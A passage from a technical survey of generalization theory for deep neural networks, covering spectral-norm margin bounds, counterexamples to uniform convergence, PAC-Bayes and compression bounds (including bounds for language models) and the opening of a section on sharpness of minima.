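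The proof replaces each layer's matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. A small error in one layer grows by at most a factor sᵢ in each later layer, so the bound contains the product of these factors. This is the worst case, in which every layer stretches its input in the most sensitive direction. If every spectral norm is 2, the product is 32 for five layers and about a million for twenty. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the Rademacher complexity of networks limited only by this product grows in proportion to it, so no proof can remove the product for that class. They left open whether some average over the actual data could replace the worst case.

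They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularization, once with true labels and once with random labels. The raw margins looked similar in the two cases, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The Lipschitz constant kept growing during training even after the generalization gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth. The normalized margins also ranked data sets sensibly, with MNIST far easier than CIFAR-10. Weight decay barely affected them. In these comparisons, the measure distinguished memorizing from learning, which VC dimension cannot do.

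### A PAC-Bayes variant, and distance from the starting point

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar formula by adding random noise to the weights. They calculated how much noise a network tolerates before its outputs move by a quarter of the margin, and then applied a PAC-Bayes bound, whose complexity term shrinks as the tolerated noise grows. The product of spectral norms appears again, because it also limits how strongly noise in one layer affects the output. In place of the sum over dᵢ, their bound has

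L · √H · √( (f₁/s₁)² + … + (f_L/s_L)² ),

where H is the width of the widest layer and fᵢ is the Frobenius norm of layer i, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The proof is shorter, but the bound is never better than that of Bartlett and colleagues except for logarithms, as Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge.

Neyshabur and colleagues also worked out when their bound could beat one based on VC dimension. For that to happen, fᵢ has to be well below √(H/L) times sᵢ, even if B times the product of spectral norms is no larger than the margin. A matrix can meet this condition if many of its units resemble each other or have negligible weights, but a matrix of unstructured random numbers doesn't. Neither bound came close to giving a useful number for real networks. Neyshabur and colleagues note that a PAC-Bayes bound computed numerically for one network was already much tighter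 than both.

These bounds are loose partly because training starts from random weights, which are already large when the network is wide. *Generalization in Deep Networks* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019; first presented at a workshop in 2017) considers an untrained network. Its training and test errors are close because its weights were chosen without looking at the data. Yet the product of its squared Frobenius norms grows at least as fast as H^(L−2), up to logarithmic factors. A norm measured from zero therefore includes the size of the initial weights, which has nothing to do with learning.

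Nagarajan and Kolter proposed measuring the distance between the trained weights and the initial ones instead. In networks with four hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance stayed flat or fell as the networks got wider, apart from a slight rise at very large widths. It increased with the share of random labels. Using this distance in the PAC-Bayes variant improves the bound by a factor of about √H, though some dependence on width remains. They could remove that dependence only for networks without nonlinearities. The distance also grew with the number of training examples n, typically at a rate between n^0.25 and n^0.4.

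### Bounds that rise with more data

This growth is a serious problem because a network trained on more examples usually does better on new data, so a bound that explains its success should fall as n grows. Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), tested whether existing bounds did. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST digits, one example per step. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The quantities changed with n roughly as follows.

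| Quantity | Change with n |
|---|---|
| Test error | falls as n^−0.43 |
| Distance from initialization | rises at least as fast as n^0.4 |
| Product of spectral norms | rises as n |
| Both spectral-norm bounds | rise at least as fast as n^0.68 |

Over the whole range, a 256-fold increase in data, these exponents mean that test error fell by a factor of about 11 while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 43. The bounds rose because the norms in the numerator grew faster than the √n in the denominator. The bounds were in the thousands or higher throughout, but their direction matters more, because a very loose bound can still point to the right cause if it shrinks in step with the true error. These bounds grew as the error fell, which gave the false impression that the networks were memorizing more and more.

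Belkin and others had earlier seen norms grow with n in kernel models and attributed this to noisy labels, but Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same growth without adding any label noise. They also trained two networks from the same starting weights on different samples. The distance between the trained networks grew with n in much the same way, so moving the reference point would not have solved the problem. The result does depend on the training settings, since the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

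A larger γ makes the complexity term smaller, at the price of counting more training examples as errors. Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, tried this in a blog post on a toy problem by setting γ to the median margin. The complexity term still rose with n, though more slowly, and perhaps levelled off at the end. (By then the bound was useless anyway, because half of the training examples counted as errors.)

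### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that these bounds were loose because they all relied on uniform convergence. To show this, they built a problem simple enough to solve by hand.

Each input has K signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part of the input is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so the signal alone determines the label. The noise part is a random Gaussian vector unrelated to the label. It has variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is close to 32.

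The classifier is linear and its weights start at zero. Gradient descent takes one step of size 1 to increase y(w·x), summed over the training examples. The gradient is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label, so the weights after the step are

signal weights = 2nu, noise weights = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + yₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is the noise part of training example i. The signal weights point in exactly the right direction. The noise weights are a record of the noise that happened to be in the training set.

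The signal weights contribute 2nu · 2u = 4 to the margin on every example. The contribution of the noise weights depends on whether the example was in the training set. For a training example, the sum includes the example's own noise vector, which adds its squared length, about 32. The other terms add little, because independent noise vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For a fresh example, every term is small for this reason, and with D = 1,000n the terms add up to a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation of about 1. The classifier then misclassifies fewer than one in 20,000 fresh examples.

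Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set, while keeping the signals and labels the same, changes the contribution of the noise weights from +32 to −32.

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 (right) |
| Fresh example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 (right) |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 (wrong) |

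So a classifier that is almost perfect on fresh data gets every example in the reversed set wrong. This failure matters because the reversed set is not unusual. A Gaussian vector is exactly as likely as its negative, so the reversed set is just as probable a training set as the original.

### Why no choice of class helps

A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits how far test error can be above or below training error for every function in a class, except on a fraction δ of possible training sets. Shrinking the class can tighten the bound, and Nagarajan and Kolter shrink it as far as possible, keeping only the functions that gradient descent returns on training sets outside that fraction.

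If δ is at most 1/4, the training sets that remain have total probability at least 3/4, whichever ones are discarded. Reversing the noise does not change probabilities, so the reversed version of a random training set also remains with probability at least 3/4, and both remain with probability at least 1/2. Nearly every training set produces a classifier with the behaviour in the table, so among these pairs there is a training set S whose classifier has a test error below ε but misclassifies every example in the reversed set S′. Because both sets remain, the classifier belongs to the class and the bound has to hold on S′. The classifier's error on S′ exceeds its test error by at least 1 − ε, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε, which makes it practically vacuous.

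Discarding the bad data sets does not help, because each function has its own. A bound can ignore a fraction δ of the data sets, but they must be the same sets for every function. The full theorem holds whenever D is at least a constant times the larger of n·ln(n/δ) and n·ln(1/ε). It also covers bounds whose value depends on the function, such as the spectral bound.

A numerical example shows the same failure in the margin bound for linear classifiers. The weight vector has length 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7. With γ = 36, the complexity term 2RB/(γ√n) is about 1.9 for every n, because the growth of the weights cancels the benefit of more data.

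Deleting the noise weights would leave a classifier with K weights, which has a tight simple bound. But gradient descent produced a different classifier, and the theorem rules out using uniform convergence to extend the bound to it.

### Two spheres

The linear problem is contrived, with noise coordinates that outnumber the examples and a signal that weakens as n grows. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore looked for the same effect in an ordinary network. They drew points in 1,000 dimensions from two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden ReLU units to tell the spheres apart. They used between 4,096 and 65,536 training examples and stopped training when 99% of them had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to 1/√n.

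To build the bad data set, they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The result is again a typical sample, because the points are uniformly distributed over both spheres. The network misclassified the whole set, even with some 60,000 points. The boundary between the two answers bulged past the other sphere near training points, but it usually ran between the spheres, as it should, near random new points.

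This part of the evidence is experimental, and Nagarajan and Kolter do not claim that every deep network behaves this way. They conjecture that overparameterized networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale, which is why the networks generalize, but that have microscopic irregularities near the training data, which make uniform convergence fail. This resembles the split between a simple part and a spiky part in benign interpolation, except that the spikes there came from wrong labels, while every label in both of these examples is correct.

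### Rescuing uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexample but not the conclusion that the method is useless. They apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained function, which they call a surrogate. The generalization gap of the trained function f is the sum of three differences:

- the test error of f minus the test error of the surrogate,
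- the generalization gap of the surrogate,
- the training error of the surrogate minus the training error of f.

Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle line. In linear regression with noisy labels, the surrogate is the smallest-weight fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from their labels. A proof can use this surrogate even though it can't be computed in practice, where the noise is unknown. Negrea and colleagues show that, for the trained function, no uniform bound can stay at or below 1.5 times the noise level, although in the benign case the true gap tends to the noise level. The surrogates, by contrast, belong to a class in which training and test error converge. In a simplified version of Nagarajan and Kolter's problem, a surrogate that discards a few bits of information about the training set is enough.

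This shows that part of a generalization bound can come from uniform convergence, but the rest has to come from other arguments. For linear regression, the final bound essentially matches one that Bartlett and others had already proved under the same conditions. The paper's first version claimed slightly weaker conditions, until Alexander Tsigler found an error. Both worked examples are far simpler than a deep network, for which somebody would first have to find a suitable surrogate.

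A bound that only limits how far the test error can exceed the training error would also avoid this problem. On the reversed data set, the classifier has a high training error and a low test error, which is the opposite of overfitting, so such a one-sided bound could still hold. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to it, but they respond that existing techniques control both directions at once and are hard to make purely one-sided. They also prove that PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, become nearly vacuous in their examples.

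For functions that fit the data perfectly, there is a natural one-sided version. In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) first confirm that ordinary uniform bounds based on weight size cannot show any learning in a linear regression problem. No uniform bound can show that test error approaches the best possible value there. They then consider, for each training set, only the small-weight functions that fit it perfectly. The classifier that fails on a reversed data set does not fit that set, so the bound no longer has to cover it. They prove a bound of this kind that is tight enough to show that the smallest-weight fit approaches the best possible error. Belkin had said there was "no reason" for uniform bounds that could explain interpolation to exist.

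*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to any class of linear predictors, provided the data are Gaussian. The bound depends on the Gaussian width of the class, which is the average distance the class extends in a random direction. It covers fits whose weights are small but not the smallest possible, and fits that minimize the sum of absolute weights. These proofs are counterexamples to the general claim that norms and uniform convergence can never explain benign interpolation. No one has matched them for deep networks, and Koehler and colleagues claim to explain benign interpolation only "in some settings".

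### Shallow networks in 2026

Work on distance from initialization has continued, mostly for networks with one hidden layer. Earlier bounds multiplied the Frobenius norm of the change in the hidden layer by the Frobenius norm of the output weights, often with an additional factor that grew with width. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, add up the contributions unit by unit instead. For a network with one output, their measure is

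|v₁| · ‖w₁ − w₁⁰‖ + |v₂| · ‖w₂ − w₂⁰‖ + … + |v_H| · ‖w_H − w_H⁰‖,

where wⱼ is the incoming weight vector of hidden unit j, wⱼ⁰ is its value before training, and vⱼ is the unit's output weight. A unit that moved a long way counts for little if the output hardly uses it. This sum is never larger than the product of the two Frobenius norms. If only one of H equally weighted units moved, it is smaller by a factor of √H. The bound adds a term for the initial network, and width enters the part that depends on this sum only through logarithms.

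Lei and Xie tested the bound on two easy tasks, telling 1s from 7s with 13,007 MNIST images and airplanes from automobiles with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The widest MNIST network had 262,144 hidden units and about 268 million weights, or some 20,000 per training example. With all constants included, the bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks, which none of the earlier bounds they computed did.

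That is a large improvement on bounds in the thousands, but a value between 0.5 and 1 is still vacuous when there are two almost equally common answers. The bound also limits only the gap between training and test loss, so the training loss must be added to it, and training stopped once the training error was below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes. Lei and Xie varied the width of the networks but not the number of examples, so their experiments don't show whether the bound falls with more data. They also prove that, for two-answer ReLU networks, their estimate of the Rademacher complexity is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible when Frobenius norms define the class. A much tighter bound would therefore need a smaller class or a different method. For deeper networks, the norm-based bounds that *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*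 (2026) describes still contain the product of spectral norms.

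## Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds (2017–2026)

Bounds based on weight size assume that every layer amplifies errors as much as it can. Trained networks usually amplify them far less, so adding a little noise to their weights, or deleting many of the weights, often barely changes the outputs. Since 2017, researchers have used this tolerance to prove the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They relied on two older tools, the Occam bound and a theorem that David McAllester proved in the late 1990s.

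### McAllester's bound

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomized network, which draws new weights from a probability distribution for every prediction. The theorem compares two distributions over weights, a prior P and a posterior Q. Researchers fix P before they see the training data. They can choose Q afterwards in any way, and usually centre it on or near the trained weights. Despite their Bayesian names, Q need not follow from Bayes' rule, and the theorem holds even if P is poorly chosen.

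Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give McAllester's bound in this form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if Q puts much of its probability on weights that are very unlikely under P. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

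If P gives a function with an L-bit description a probability of 2^(−L), and Q always picks that function, the divergence is L ln 2, the same as the description-length term in the Occam bound. The divergence can be smaller if Q is spread over many settings of the weights that work equally well, because it doesn't include the bits needed to specify one of them.

For neural networks, P and Q are usually Gaussian, with each weight drawn independently. A weight with prior mean w₀ and variance λ, and posterior mean w and variance s, adds

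½ ( s/λ − 1 + (w − w₀)²/λ + ln(λ/s) )

to the divergence. This is zero if training leaves the weight's distribution as it was. Pinning the weight down to a tenth of its prior standard deviation costs about 1.8 nats, even if its mean has not moved. A network with a million weights can therefore have a small divergence if most of them can vary freely without harm. (This tolerance is closely related to sharpness.)

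With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 1,000 nats gives a complexity term of 0.10, 5,000 nats gives 0.22, and 50,000 nats gives 0.71. A useful bound therefore requires a divergence of at most roughly 0.1 nats per training example.

Langford and Seeger later proved a sharper version. For two biased coins that land on "mistake" with probabilities q and p, write kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

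kl(training error ‖ test error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1),

where both errors are averages under Q. With no training mistakes and a divergence of 5,000 nats, this limits the test error to 0.095 instead of 0.22.

### The first useful figure

Langford and Caruana had already computed such bounds in 2001, for networks with two hidden units and a few hundred training examples. They varied one weight at a time to see how much change it could take. That method fails for large networks, where changing a single weight often has no visible effect even though large groups of weights matter a great deal.

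Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, minimized the bound itself by gradient descent. They trained an ordinary network on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, until it made almost no mistakes. Then they placed a Gaussian posterior around its weights and adjusted every mean and variance for 200,000 steps to lower the sum of the training loss and the complexity term. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, which do not depend on the data, so that the divergence measured only how far the weights had moved from initialization.

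For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.01 nats per weight. The bound on test error was 16.1%. The randomized network misclassified 3.4% of the test images, and the original network misclassified 1.8%. For the same network trained on random labels, the divergence was 201,131 nats and the bound was necessarily vacuous.

However, the bound did not rank networks well. Across six architectures it ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, and it was highest for a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units. Yet the ordinary version of that network had a test error of 1.5%, lower than that of the 600-unit network with the lowest bound.

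### Layers that damp noise

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, found Dziugaite and Roy's method creative but thought it gave little insight into which properties of a network help it generalize. They looked for such a property in VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly and classified 92.45% of held-out images correctly. They added random noise, a tenth of the length of the input vector, to one layer's input and tracked its effect through the later layers. The relative error shrank rapidly from layer to layer.

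A simple matrix shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer scales its 1,000-dimensional input by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along all the others. A signal along the first direction becomes ten times longer. Random noise spreads over all 1,000 directions, so its typical length falls to about a third. Noise that starts at 10% of the signal's length ends up at about 0.3%. A bound based on the spectral norm, which is 10 here, must allow for the noise growing tenfold too.

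Arora and colleagues measure this effect with the layer cushion, the smallest value over all training examples of

‖Ax‖ / ( ‖A‖_F · ‖x‖ ),

where A is the layer's weight matrix, x is the layer's input and ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The cushion is 0.95 for the signal in the example above, and about 0.03 for a matrix of unstructured random numbers of the same width. Training raised the cushions of VGG-19 well above their initial values, especially in the higher layers. A smaller network trained on random labels had lower cushions than the same network trained on true ones.

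Damping makes compression possible. Before seeing the data, draw k random matrices with entries +1 and −1. For each of them, store one number, the sum of its entries multiplied by the corresponding entries of A. Averaging the random matrices, each multiplied by its stored number, gives an approximation to A. The error in this approximation behaves like random noise, so later layers damp it, and k can be small if the cushions are large. If the result is a network with q stored numbers, each of which can take r values, and its outputs on the training images stay within γ of the original ones, then with high probability

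test error of the compressed network ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + a term of order √( q ln r / n ).

For VGG-19, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula for q gave only 1% to 3% of the number of weights in the layers from the ninth upwards. The lower layers hardly compressed, and for the sixth layer the formula gave 3.5 million, more than the layer's 590,000 weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the bound was still vacuous. But it was many orders of magnitude better than the earlier bounds based on weight size, the best of which came to about 10^15 on the same network. Like test error, it also kept falling after training error had almost reached zero.

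### Shorter codes for image classifiers

Engineers had meanwhile developed ways to shrink networks to fit on phones. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) applied these methods and counted the bits needed to encode the compressed network. They deleted most of the weights, rounded the rest to a short list of values, and encoded the values and their positions. They then added noise to the remaining weights and used a PAC-Bayes bound to subtract unneeded precision from the bit count.

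This reduced MobileNet, a small network for ImageNet, from 5.93 megabytes to 452 kilobytes, and the noise correction brought the effective size down to 350 kilobytes. That is about 2 million nats, or 1.6 per training image. The resulting bound on test error was 96.5%. Random guessing has an error of 99.9%, and the pruned network's error on the validation images was about 40%. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have a sharp bound if it fitted into 30 kilobytes.

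They also proved a result in the opposite direction, that overfitting limits how far a network can be compressed on average. A network that overfits is right more often on its training examples than on fresh ones, so its behaviour reveals which examples it was trained on, and it must therefore contain information about them. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, pruning half of the weights barely reduced training accuracy, even for networks that had memorized random labels. With further pruning, accuracy fell sooner in networks trained on a larger share of random labels.

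Lotfi and colleagues made networks compressible from the start. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is now a fixed random matrix, and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Training changes only w, and a description of the network needs only w, because θ₀ and P do not depend on the data. They also learned a few values to which the entries of w could be rounded, and gave the commonest values the shortest codes. A longer w fits the data better but takes more bits, so they chose its length to minimize the bound.

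Their best MNIST network took 0.38 kilobytes, the space of fewer than 100 ordinary 32-bit weights, and had a bound of 11.6%, compared with the 46% that Zhou and colleagues had computed for MNIST. The bound was 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet, where the network's description took about 46 kilobytes. That description adds only about 0.2 nats per ImageNet image, so by the sharper version of McAllester's bound, the compressed network must have misclassified more than 70% of its training images. The ImageNet bound is therefore high mainly because compression made the classifier much less accurate.

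Networks trained on small random batches and networks trained on all the data at once had nearly the same bounds, 74.7% and 75.3% for one architecture on CIFAR-10. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent makes little difference, at least for these bounds.

### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did. This loss has no upper limit, and neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so the standard theorems do not apply directly.

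Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the independent examples. They mixed the model's predictions with a small uniform probability for every token, which limits how large the loss can be. They trained versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in a compressed form similar to θ₀ + Pw.

For the smallest version, with 124 million weights, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The compressed model's actual loss on fresh text was 10.53 bits, and it often generated ungrammatical text. GPT-2 trained in the ordinary way had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76. Compressed versions with up to 849 million weights had slightly lower bounds than the smallest one.

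Counting tokens instead of documents provides far more data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, consider models trained with the most efficient balance between model size and data, which is about 20 tokens for every weight. Storing each weight in 3 bits then takes about 0.1 nats per training token. They call this quantity C, and for a vocabulary of V tokens the gap is at most

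C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + (the rise in training loss caused by rounding the weights).

Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Finzi and colleagues report that the four terms are typically about 1.2, 0.5, 0.03 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. The training loss is about 2 nats per token, so the bound is about 3.8, compared with 10.8 for guessing. C stays the same as models grow, but the last two terms shrink, so the bound improves with scale. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights.

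This bound is much better and applies to a much better model, although the actual generalization gap is close to zero for models that see their training text only once. The bound concerns what would happen if each next token were drawn again after the same preceding text from the training set, so it does not directly cover new documents.

### Priors trained on part of the data

Bounds can be much lower when the prior is learned from part of the data. The theorem still holds as long as the data used for the prior are separate from the data used to compute the bound. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained a prior on half of MNIST, trained the posterior on all of it, and computed the bound from the other half. For a four-layer network, the bound was 1.55% and the measured test error was 1.04%. With a prior centred on random weights,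 the same architecture had a bound of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%.

In the first of these runs, however, the network at the center of the prior already had a test error of 1.04%, and the divergence was only about 3 nats. Almost all the learning had happened before the part of training that the bound covers.

Lotfi and colleagues argued in 2022 that such bounds are little more than a held-out test. If the divergence is close to zero, the bound just tests a finished network on data it has not seen. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured an error rate of 1.27% on the second half of the data. For a network with that error rate on 30,000 fresh images, the held-out bound is about 1.4%, slightly tighter than the 1.55% bound. When the second stage of training contributed more, the bound was looser. In one CIFAR-10 run, that stage lowered the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%, and the bound was 37.3%.

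Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues aim to train on all the available data and still get a guarantee. Where the learning takes place doesn't matter for that practical purpose, but it does matter if the bound is meant to explain the learning.

The held-out bound shows the difference clearly. Dziugaite and Roy's original network misclassified 1.8% of 10,000 test images. With 95% confidence, its true error p therefore satisfies

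kl(0.018 ‖ p) ≤ ln(20) / 10,000,

which means that p is at most 2.2%. The PAC-Bayes bound for the randomized version was 16.1%. The held-out bound works just as well for the network that memorized random labels. That network got 50.8% of the test images wrong, and its true error is at most about 52%. The calculation uses only the number of test images and the number of mistakes, so it would give the same answer for a lookup table or a human with the same score.

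### How far from tight

The table lists the main results, in percent unless it gives another unit. For the compressed image classifiers of Lotfi and colleagues, the fourth column shows the error of an ordinary uncompressed network on the same data for comparison. For the results of Finzi and colleagues, it shows the training loss, which is close to the test loss.

| Bound from | Data and network | Bound | Measured error | Guessing |
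|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior fixed without data** | | | | |
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST in two classes, 600 hidden units | 16.1 | 3.4 | 50 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, four layers | 21.7 | 5.1 | 90 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST, compressed LeNet-5 | 11.6 | 0.9 (ordinary network) | 90 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, compressed network | 58.2 | 7.6 (VGG-19) | 90 |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet, pruned MobileNet | 96.5 | 40 | 99.9 |
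| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet, compressed MobileViT | 93.5 | 22.2 (Inception) | 99.9 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Web text, compressed GPT-2 | 12.12 bits | 10.53 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Finzi and colleagues | Text, typical model with 3-bit weights | about 5.5 bits | about 2.9 bits | 15.6 bits |
| **Prior trained on part of the data** | | | | |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, four layers | 1.55 | 1.04 | 90 |
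| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 16.7 | 14.8 | 90 |

Only the last two rows are close to tight. The other bounds for image classifiers are either several times the measured error or not far below the error from guessing. The bound of Finzi and colleagues is far below the loss from guessing, but still almost twice the training loss. The bound for the compressed GPT-2 is close to the model's measured loss, but only because that loss is so high. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues write in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that no bound has yet satisfactorily described the performance of current networks.

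Some of the looseness comes from crude measures of the network's complexity. An independent Gaussian for each weight cannot represent weights that may change together but not separately. Dziugaite and Roy also point out that large networks have many symmetries, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. A bound that counted all these equivalent settings together might be substantially smaller. Lotfi and colleagues doubt that their codes for image classifiers are close to the shortest possible. Nobody knows how much tighter the bounds could get, because the shortest description of a network is not computable.

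### Which network has the guarantee

No bound in the table with a data-free prior applies to the network people would normally train and use. Dziugaite and Roy's bound covers a randomized network with about twice the error of the original. The GPT-2 bound covers a model whose loss in bits per token is more than twice that of the ordinary GPT-2. Arora and colleagues' theorem likewise covers only the compressed network, which agrees with the original on the training images but could disagree on new ones.

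Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, closed this gap with a framework that extends the bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original network, but the bounds remain vacuous. There are also PAC-Bayes bounds that hold for a single draw from Q instead of the average over all draws. These replace the divergence with ln(Q(w)/P(w)), where w is the drawn weights, but w is still a noisy version of the trained weights.

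*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes a newer approach that applies PAC-Bayes theory to the whole set of weights that training passes through. The complexity term then depends on the shape of that path, such as how spread out its points are. The bounds also contain a term for how strongly the path depends on the data. Researchers cannot compute this second term for practical training methods, and the latest versions replace it with an assumption that changing a few training examples changes the path only a little.

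### Where the short description comes from

In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues tested what makes image classifiers compressible. They compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, with a fully connected network of the same size, about 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network fitted the data with a shorter description and had a better bound. They then scrambled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that filters detect. The convolutional network became much less compressible and lost its advantage, while the fully connected network was unaffected. With shuffled labels, every bound for both networks was 100%, because any description long enough to fit the labels was longer than the data.

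A short description exists because photographs have a structure that suits the network. Given this description, the bound limits the error. It does not explain why photographs have this structure, or why ordinary training should find a function that exploits it. The experiments give little evidence on the second question because the compressed networks did not come from ordinary training. Lotfi and colleagues restricted them to a few directions in advance and used the bound to choose how many.

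Like any Occam bound, these bounds also depend on the choice of code. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalization, and that calling a property "simplicity" does not establish the connection. The compression bounds do not establish it either, since they would also hold for an unnatural code. A fairly natural code works for photographs, but this is an observation about photographs and networks. Lotfi and colleagues make no claim about the converse, that every network that generalizes well has a short description.

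## Sharpness of the minimum (1997–2026)

The PAC-Bayes bounds are small when most of a network's weights can change without much effect on the training loss. Since the 1990s, researchers had studied this property as the flatness of minima, settings of the weights at which no small change lowers the loss. By 2017, a popular hypothesis was that stochastic gradient descent generalizes well because it finds flat minima. Measuring flatness requires only the loss near the trained weights, while computing the divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound requires a prior.

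### Measuring sharpness

At a minimum the loss has no slope, so a small change δ in the weights raises it by about

½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The usual measures of sharpness are the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and the trace, tr H, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

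One can estimate both the largest eigenvalue λ_max and the trace of the Hessian H by moving the weights and measuring how much the loss rises. Moving them a small distance ρ from the minimum raises the loss by at most about ½ρ²λ_max. Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight raises it by about ½σ² tr H on average.

Worst-case and average sharpness can rank two minima differently. Suppose one minimum has curvature 100 in a single direction and is flat in 9,999 others, while another has curvature 1 in all 10,000. The first has the larger λ_max (100 against 1), but the smaller trace (100 against 10,000).

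### Why a flat minimum needs fewer bits

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, based their case for flatness on description length. They put a box around the trained weights, extending Δ either way for each weight, and chose it so that the network's outputs hardly change inside it. A weight can then be written down by repeatedly halving its range and recording in one bit which half contains the weight, until the remaining interval lies inside the box. For a weight between −1 and 1, this takes at most four bits if Δ is 1/8, and at most eleven if Δ is 1/1024. Up to a constant, the total number of bits is minus the logarithm of the box's volume.

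Their training method added an estimate of this bit count to the loss. They tried it on 200 points with noisy labels, where no classifier could have an error rate below 9.27%. On fresh data, ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above this limit, while ten networks trained for flatness were at most 0.25 points above it. The method also effectively shut down all but one of the 20 hidden units, so the flat networks were also much smaller.

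PAC-Bayes theory replaces the box with random noise. Take a prior P centred at zero and a posterior Q centred at the trained weights w, both Gaussian with variance σ² in every weight. The divergence between them is then ‖w‖²/(2σ²), and the average training loss under Q is about

L(w) + ½σ² tr H,

where L(w) is the training loss without noise. More noise reduces the divergence but raises the training loss. If one minimum has a hundredth of the trace of another, σ can be ten times larger for the same rise in loss, which divides the divergence by 100. This assumes that the weights are the same size at both minima, since the bound depends on weight size and sharpness together.

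### Small and large batches

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived the idea to explain a practical problem. Large batches let engineers spread each training step over many processors, but the resulting networks often did worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks both with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

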